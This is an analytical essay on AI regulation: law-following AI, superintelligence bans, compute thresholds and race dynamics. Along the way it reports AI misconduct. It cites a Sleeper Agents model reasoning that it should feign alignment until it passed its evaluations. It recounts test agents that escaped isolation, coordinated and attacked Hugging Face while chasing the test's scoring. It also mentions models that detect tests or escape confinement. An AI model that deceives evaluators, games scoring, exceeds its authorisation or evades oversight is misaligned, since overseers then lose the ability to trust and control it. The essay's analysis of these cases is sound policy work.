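Once wages are gone, people can live only on what they own or what a government gives them. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would send nearly all income to the owners of capital, and that inequality would keep growing without heavy, internationally coordinated taxes on wealth. They assume that today's shares and land titles would still be valid.

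The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already questioned that assumption in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). He compares future human owners to the landed aristocrats of the industrial revolution, who began with most of the wealth and lost their dominance to people who were better at running the new economy.

If the economy grew a thousandfold and people's share of it fell from 100% to 1%, they would still have ten times as much as before. But that share would buy little if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy. Property rights also depend on officials to enforce them. The Van Rensselaers kept their estate through two changes of sovereign because each new government sent sheriffs to collect the rent.

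Voters might take the property before machines do. If people still controlled the state, those without wages might vote for the wealth taxes that Trammell and Patel propose, or go further. Property is safest from machines when governments are strong, but strong governments could also redistribute it. That may be good for most citizens, but an investor who buys shares today as insurance against automation is relying on both machines and voters to respect shareholders' ownership.

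### Building obedience in

Hanson, Salib and Goldstein look for reasons why machines might choose to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design them to obey it. Their concern is AI agents that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and could therefore break the law as competently. A law-following agent would refuse an order to break the law. An earlier post by O'Keefe, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines such a system as one designed to comply rigorously with a defined set of human rules, interpreting them by legal methods as if they applied to a person. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents are law-following before entrusting them with public power.

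Most laws apply to persons, and AI systems are not legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an analogue in Spanish law but treats the idea's technical feasibility as a separate question. Salib and Goldstein argue that duties without rights would have no deterrent effect. That objection does not apply to a law-following agent, which would obey because of its training rather than fear of punishment.

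A reader of Hanson's post objected in 2009 that if engineers can make robots obey the law, they can presumably give them other values too, such as non-violence. Obedience to law is itself a value that training has to instil, so law-following AI does not avoid the problem of giving AI the right values. Its advantage is that statutes and judgments are public and detailed, citizens can change them, and developers can test AI against them.

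Tests are less informative when a system can recognise them. Salib and Goldstein note that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, a model with unwanted goals reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. AI more capable than its testers would be even harder to catch. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 32 authors include Salib, calls law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

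*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to states, which would deploy agents that follow instructions but refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty. The treaty might forbid agents to attack critical infrastructure, support coups or carry out uncontrollably rapid AI research. If this worked, a state could make promises that its agents would keep. But the proposal covers only agents deployed by states, not by private companies, and a state would still have to convince others that it had no agents in reserve that were not bound by the treaty.

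### Who decides what the law requires

An AI agent has to decide whether an action is lawful before it acts, so it would interpret the law first, and a court could correct it only afterwards. *Treaty-Following AI* considers two arrangements for interpreting treaties. Agents could apply the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or the parties could write special rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal to settle disputes.

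Suppose a treaty bans "uncontrollably rapid" AI research and a government tells an agent to speed up its model's training code. The wording sets no numerical limit. An agent that refused whenever a lawyer could object would be useless for much ordinary work, while one that went ahead whenever it could find a legal defence would rarely refuse. The drafters could tell it to stop and ask a tribunal, but if a ruling took six months, the wait would itself pause research. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their article as a first step that leaves many important questions open.

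Someone also has to choose which laws the agents follow. A critic commenting on *Law-Following AI 1* argued that AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replied that he had never proposed obedience to every law, and that he thought enough laws were probably worth following for the proposal to matter. But a government that could choose those laws would control the agents. In Germany after March 1933, obedient agents would have carried out the cabinet's decrees, because the Enabling Act gave them the force of law.

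Officials sometimes disagree about who has authority, as South Korea's president and legislators did over martial law. An AI agent in place of the soldiers ordered to enforce it would have had to decide which instruction was valid, and so take a side in a constitutional crisis. Developers could settle such questions beforehand by programming agents to obey the courts, but that would shift much power to judges and whoever appoints them.

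### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reviewed the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

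The incident shows that agents can go well beyond their authorisation while pursuing an ordinary goal, without any wish to harm people. It also weakens Hanson's third premise, since hundreds of agents coordinated on something forbidden before anyone stopped them. But they risked no punishment and had no property to lose, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how machines would act under the laws that Hanson, Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

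The attack also does not show that far more capable systems would rebel. The agents were pursuing a high score in a test, and people could still investigate and contain them. More capable systems might understand their limits better and respect them, or they might only become better at hiding what they did. The attack is stronger evidence that developers can misjudge their control over their agents, since they believed the agents were isolated when they were not. A court can order a company to shut down its AI, but the order is useless if the company does not know what the AI is doing or can no longer stop it.

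## What the proposed bans would forbid

A ban would apply before a dangerous AI system existed, and engineers would need to know before they started whether their work was legal. Drafters therefore have to define something that may not exist yet. They have tried to define it by what a system can do, how much computing its training takes, and how developers use AI to make more AI.

The proposals also differ in how long they would last. A ban forbids a kind of AI until legislators change the law. A pause stops work until a stated condition is met, and a speed limit slows work without stopping it.

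In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for a "prohibition" but is a pause in these terms. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Statement has no legal force, and it leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

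### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

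The sponsors changed their description of what the ban covers within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their statement of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, even if it lacks general intelligence.

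The ban would also cover some systems that are not superintelligent. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from Hong Kong, lists "precursor" traits that the bill would prohibit, including evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and recursive self-improvement. On a literal reading, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had one of these traits. According to the sponsors' summaries, officials would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to repair such a system instead of destroying it.

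The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill's pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations would stop developers from avoiding the law by changing the type of arithmetic. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train a finished model) a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. People could keep using models already on the market, but a developer that found a security flaw in one might not be allowed to retrain it.

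The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The president would therefore have considerable power over how long it lasted, and could prolong it by leaving senior posts empty or shorten it by quickly appointing people who favoured lenient rules.

After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop or distribute advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that officials could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Company decision-makers, and individuals working outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the law recklessly. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government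 could also dissolve an offending company and seize its assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

### Bills that stop short of a ban

Sanders had tried a different approach in a bill printed on 25 March, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Inspectors can recognise a building site more easily than a superintelligence, but the moratorium would let companies use their existing data centres for any kind of training.

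In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would make testing compulsory. It applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy information about these systems, and a clause reproduced on Congress.wiki would fine violators at least $1 million a day. In Britain, a private member's bill that Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025 would create an AI authority but would not prohibit superintelligence.

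### MIRI's draft agreement

A national ban would leave other countries free to continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* credits MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, among other early writers, with warning that self-improving AI could quickly escape human oversight.

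MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10²³. Developers can estimate a run's compute beforehand. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nine times MIRI's limit but just under the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

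The table converts the thresholds into numbers of H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It assumes a 30-day run in which each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum.

| Training compute | Rule that starts at this level | H100 chips needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring in MIRI's draft | About 10 |
| 10²⁴ | Prohibition in MIRI's draft | About 1,000 |
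| 10²⁵ | Pause in the Sanders and Casar bill | About 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | Compulsory testing in S. 2938 | About 100,000 |

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. MIRI's limit would therefore forbid training GPT-4 again by the original methods. The 10²⁵ threshold would also cover that training run, but the run would use only about twice the threshold amount.

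Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and about 10²² in a little over six. The proposed US department could adjust its threshold annually, but to keep the same capabilities covered it would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year, and more and more ordinary research would need permission.

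MIRI's draft would therefore also stop research on better and more efficient ways of training AI, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. If these restrictions succeeded, the compute limit would remain effective for longer, but if researchers kept finding better methods in secret, it would lose its effect without anyone visibly breaking it.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His November essay instead outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The company could repeat this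 process with each successor indefinitely, so the limit is not a ban.

The feedback model gives a rough idea of the effect. With *r* = 1.5 and a first doubling of four months, ten doublings of capability take about 17½ months. If each new AI model brings one doubling and the rule keeps successive models at least 90 days apart, the first two doublings are unaffected because they already take longer than that, and each later one takes three months. Capability still rises a thousandfold, but over about 31 months, or about 24 with a 60-day minimum.

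A compulsory wait would set a minimum time for each cycle of the loop, and Ord showed that such a minimum rules out infinite growth by any date. It would not limit how much each model could improve on the last. The delay would also be shorter than calculated here if the previous model could do most of the work on its successor during the wait.

### Four hard cases

The proposals seem clearest for a machine that is obviously beyond human control, and the following cases are harder. The process column refers to a rule like Amodei's. MIRI's research restrictions are covered separately below.

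| Case | Line drawn by capability | Line drawn by training compute | Line drawn by process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier model | Depends on which people and tasks count | Covered above the threshold | Must wait before helping to build a successor |
| Superhuman system for one science | Allowed unless it could cause a catastrophe | Covered only if it is very large | Allowed if it does no AI research |
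| Small model refined past the threshold | Forbidden once it is capable enough | Depends on whether all its training counts | Must wait if developers use it for AI research |
| Published paper on training methods | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

On the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released its frontier model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. Under the "match or exceed" wording, a prosecutor could have used his remark as evidence that OpenAI had released a banned system. The later wording weakens that case because matching human performance is no longer enough, and "most domains" has replaced a broad range of tasks.

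But "human performance" could mean the performance of an average adult, a good professional or the best expert alive. A model that beat the average adult in 80 of 100 tested domains and the best expert in 30 would exceed human performance in most domains by the first standard but fall well short by the last. The result could also depend on whether officials counted mathematics as one domain or ten. This model would clearly be legal under the Statement's description, which covers only systems that outperform everyone at nearly everything.

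Such vagueness is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because US courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. A 20-year sentence would invite a challenge on those grounds. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the department publish a list of tests and pass marks. Developers would then have a reason to build models that do badly on those tests, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

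Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person could, but it exceeds people in only one domain, so the main definition in the Sanders and Casar bill would not cover it. A biology model that could design a pandemic virus might still be illegal under the bill's clause on destroying humanity or its clause on weapons design, even if the model could do nothing else.

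A compute threshold applies regardless of what a model is for. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly more than MIRI's limit. MIRI's draft would let the agency overseeing the agreement make exceptions for fields such as medicine. Such exceptions could allow models like ESM3, but officials would have to judge what a large model can do, which a compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

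Suppose a company trains the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model described above and publishes its parameters. A second company downloads the model and trains it for another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither company has used 10²⁵ FLOP, but the finished model has taken 1.1 × 10²⁵. If the limit applies to all the training a model has received, the second company has broken the law, though it may not know how much compute the first company used. If the limit applies to each company's training separately, several companies could take turns training the same model, with no limit on the total compute.

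MIRI's separate limit on further training covers much of this gap, and the second company would have exceeded it twentyfold. But the limit would not cover every way to improve a model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on answers from a large one, so the small model gains from the large one's training without repeating it. Developers can also improve results by giving a finished model more time to reason or better software tools, neither of which adds to its training compute. A capability rule would cover all these methods, but a developer might not learn that it had built an illegal system until it tested the finished system.

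Amodei's rule has a similar weakness. A company could improve one model a little every week and say that it never released a new one. Legislators would have to decide how large a change starts the waiting period and what counts as a model helping to build its successor. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a rule against any help would stop much of the company's daily work for up to three months after each release, unless staff went back to the older model.

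### Published research and free speech

A paper on training methods is not an AI system and uses almost no compute, so neither a capability rule nor a compute rule would cover it. But a paper that showed how to train the same models with a tenth of the compute would leave every compute threshold ten times too high to catch them. MIRI's research restrictions are meant to prevent this. In the United States, they would conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. A treaty would not remove the conflict, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

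The closest American precedent concerns the hydrogen bomb. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

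In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced the design together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government sued to stop publication. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He treated this case differently partly because Congress had authorised injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act, and partly because wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war.

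The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ever decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

The case offers only limited support for a ban on AI papers. Warren's order was a trial judge's temporary ruling about the design of a specific weapon. Most training methods are useful for translation and medical imaging as well as for dangerous systems, and a single paper might make training only 5% cheaper. The government would struggle to show that such a paper threatened the immediate and irreparable harm that Warren saw in Morland's article. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment also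 protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Congress would have more freedom to regulate experiments than publications. A law against running a large training job regulates conduct, even if scientists are running it. The government can also make secrecy a condition of certain jobs. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced an agreement requiring a former CIA officer, Frank Snepp, to submit his writing for review before publication. A licensing law might require similar agreements from employees of frontier laboratories, but these wouldn't bind an outsider who independently discovered a laboratory's methods.

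### Prospects in the next Congress

Both versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act were still in committee in November 2026. Unless Congress acts first, they will lapse in January 2027 and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda from "day 1".

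That does not mean the party has adopted the bill. When Sanders and Casar presented it, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as a sign of how the party's progressive wing was approaching AI. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff. Other legislators want less drastic measures. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

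*DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* (Novak) reports early results that gave Democrats at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, with two Senate and 25 House races undecided. Even if they won every remaining race, they would have 56 senators, four fewer than the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. At least 11 Republican senators and 13 Republican representatives would therefore have to join a united Democratic party.

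### The White House Accord

For now, federal policy relies mainly on voluntary commitments. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

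The signatories made four commitments, which RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently, and a board committee will oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

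The Accord covers training as well as release, so it applies at the stage when OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face. But it contains no capability limit, compute threshold or waiting period. A company could keep all four commitments and still build a superintelligence, provided it monitored the system and corrected the faults it found. RedState's columnist, who spent 30 years in regulated industries such as medical devices, noted that the Accord also lacks standards for auditors to apply. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks voluntary commitments like these may still shape what people expect of a reasonable company over time, even one that did not sign.

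On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most documents. His science adviser has until late November to propose a statutory definition, which only Congress can enact. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one and can refer to a spam filter, whereas Sanders and Casar use "artificial superintelligence" for a machine they want to ban.

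## The case for a ban and the reply that someone else would build it

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence differ over its wording and length, but most of them rely on the same four premises:

1. Superintelligence could end human control over the future.
2. Nobody will find a reliable way to make it safe before somebody builds it.
3. A ban would stop the work, rather than move it abroad or underground.
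4. The benefits that people would lose, or have to wait for, are worth giving up.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the American computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the case in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He wanted researchers to give up dangerous work in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. The best-known defenders of a ban today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. Among the critics, Kurzweil mainly attacked the third premise, and Amodei rejects the second and third. The American law professor John McGinnis disputes nearly all of the argument.

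### Loss of control

Joy traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, in which one passage described people relying on machines for more and more decisions until turning them off "would amount to suicide". The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, which resembles the account of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues gave 25 years later.

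Miotti (2026) describes a faster loss in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Countries plan their defence on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons, but a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any country's security forces. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add that such a system might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival.

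In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) thought this fear came from imagining machines as people. Animals put their own welfare first because ancestors that did so left more offspring, but AI has no such history and need not want power. McGinnis accepted that AI might be indifferent to people, but he thought indifference much easier to correct than malice because programmers could make AI give weight to human values.

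McGinnis was right that AI need not want power for its own sake, but Scher and colleagues do not assume that it would. They argue that an AI merely indifferent to people could kill everyone. McGinnis's remedy is also less plausible now, because developers no longer program an AI system's behavior directly. Training sets hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a particular goal. McGinnis conceded that a will to power might emerge from some line of research, and the first premise claims only that loss of control is possible.

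The rest of the argument depends on how likely such a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year, and Amodei has given 10% to 25%. These are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, so even agreement among them would be weak evidence.

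### Safety in time

Scher and colleagues think the failures of current models show that developers are far from being able to control stronger ones. Users can still trick frontier models into giving answers that developers have tried to block, and the models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Miotti quotes Amodei as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

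Amodei nevertheless believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. McGinnis took a similar position in 2010, when he proposed that panels of scientists award government grants for "friendly AI", as the US National Institutes of Health do for medical research.

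Some developers hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that an early AI doing this research would either have to share its developers' aims already or do useful work under their control. A weak system might not solve the problem quickly, and a stronger one would pose the danger the research was meant to remove. They accept that the plan might work, but they think nobody should be confident enough to stake everyone's life on it.

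Amodei and the campaigners are closer on this premise than their conclusions suggest. He accepts that safety work needs more time than the present pace allows, which is why he proposes a speed limit. Common Dreams (2026) reports several objections to his plan. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks progress could still accelerate dramatically if the waits last only 60 to 90 days. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so case-by-case approval could give risky work official backing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

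Bullock's point is a reason to doubt that Anthropic will fight for strong rules, but it does not show that the rules would fail. Westover and Sheffield's objection is more serious, because a regulator who cannot trust the tests does not know when to hold a model back.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that safety researchers might learn fastest once they have the dangerous system in front of them. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, then perhaps another year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his models, the best plan is to build the system quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

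That plan requires developers to confine the system while they study it, which Vinge thought impractical. A system that thinks a million times faster than its developers would get a year of thinking time every half-minute, and he had little doubt that it would find a way out. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so developers who wait until one is about to may pause too late. By then, more countries would also own more chips. The second premise is plausible at the present pace of development but less certain if development slows, because researchers would have more time to find a method.

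### Whether a ban only moves the work

In 1993, Vinge gave the standard reply to proposals for a ban. He argued that progress towards a singularity would continue even if every government feared it, because each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that safety rules built into a machine, if strict enough to work, would make it less able than unrestricted versions, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

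Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", from his essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It resembles Vinge's claim but is more general and gives no date. A ban that delayed superintelligence by a century would be consistent with the conjecture, and a century might be long enough to learn how to build the system safely. Vinge's objection depends on the stronger claim that rivals would continue the work and succeed soon.

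Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril*. He thought that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide", and that abandoning a broad field would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. Nanotechnology, for instance, consisted of many projects with different aims, so there was no central effort to stop. But he accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad a prohibition should be.

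A ban limited to superintelligence is narrower than the one Kurzweil rejected. Whether his objection still applies depends on how precisely officials can separate work on superintelligence from other AI research. The drafting problems in the Sanders and Casar bill and in MIRI's agreement suggest that officials could separate the two only roughly.

McGinnis argued that if the United States gave up advanced AI alone, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. He expected a global agreement to fail as nuclear disarmament had, and thought AI even harder to police than bombs because there are many routes to it and people can do the research "in a garage". Joy had suggested that scientists swear a kind of Hippocratic oath. McGinnis answered that many would refuse, that governments would not let others keep their word, and that even the willing could not tell in advance which discoveries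 would lead to dangerous AI.

Nobody could train a frontier model in a garage in 2026. Miotti points out that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The data centres that house the chips use as much power as small cities. But McGinnis may still turn out to be right. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 16 chips can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, a fiftieth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. If algorithmic progress continues at a factor of three a year, then about three and a half years from now a year-long run on those chips could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁵ FLOP model.

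Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, but they want one here partly because progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Another such jump could come with little warning.

### A race between two states

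Vinge, Kurzweil and McGinnis assume that rivals would rather race than stop. A simple game shows when that is true. Two states each choose to stop or race. If both stop, each gets 1. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 2 and the loser 0.5, and two racers are equally likely to win. One state's average payoffs are:

| | Other state stops | Other state races |
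|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − *p*) |
| Race | 2 × (1 − *p*) | 1.25 × (1 − *p*) |

If the other state races, a state always does better by racing too, since 1.25 is more than 0.5. If the other state stops, racing is better only when 2 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, so *p* must be below 0.5. Both states prefer a race to a joint halt when 1.25 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, so *p* must be below 0.2.

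Below 0.2, neither side gains anything from a treaty. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain from a joint halt, but each would gain more by racing, even if it were certain the other would stop. Trust alone is therefore not enough, and the parties would need inspections and penalties that make cheating unprofitable.

When *p* is above 0.5, neither state gains by racing after the other has stopped, so a joint halt is stable. A race is also stable, because a state that expects the other to race will race too. A state should stop if it thinks the probability that the other will stop is higher than 0.75(1 − *p*) ÷ (1.25*p* − 0.25).

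| *p* | Payoff to each if both race | Payoff from racing alone | Confidence needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.8 | No level is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.4 | No level is enough |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.6 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 9% |

The payoffs are invented, but they show that people who agree about the incentives can still disagree about a ban because they disagree about *p*. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book. They think people who expect countries to defect are imagining a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. They accept that some state might be reckless enough to try at those odds. But they believe that death is close to certain, and that leaders who understood this would keep a treaty out of fear for their own lives.

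Convincing only one state is not enough, however. Suppose one government puts *p* at 0.05 and the other at 0.9. The first will race whatever the second does. The second expects a payoff of 0.05 if it stops and 0.125 if it races, so it races too, even though it expects the race to end in disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an alliance of frightened powers could change the unconvinced government's calculation by threatening force. In the game, the threat would have to reduce a lone racer's payoff by at least 0.9 to cancel the gain from racing at *p* = 0.05.

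Amodei argues against a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The game supports this argument against a unilateral pause but gives a different result for a joint one. If losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, the loser's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0, and each racer can expect only 1 − *p*. A joint halt then beats a joint race at any level of risk. However, each state would need more confidence that the other would stop (43% at *p* = 0.7, up from 36%), because a state that stopped alone would get nothing. Fear of a rival is therefore a reason both to want a joint halt and to demand strong evidence that the rival has stopped.

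### Careful and careless racers

In the game, two racers are no more dangerous than one. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman drop that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster.

If each team knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is, and considers losing as bad as a disaster, the trailing team will drop every precaution to catch up. The leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Extra teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about one another's progress can also increase it, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

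With this change, it can be rational for a state to stop even if its rival continues. If a lone racer had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and two racers had an 85% chance, a state facing a determined rival would get 0.25 by stopping and about 0.19 by racing. With the lone racer's risk still at 50%, stopping is better whenever a second racer would raise the danger above 80%. The objection that someone else would build it is therefore incomplete, because it also matters whether the other builder would be more careful without competition.

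The same reasoning can count against a ban. If careful developers obey it and careless ones do not, the ban leaves development to the people most likely to cause a disaster. Kurzweil had this worry about terrorists, and it is why McGinnis wanted the United States to stay ahead.

### How long a lead lasts

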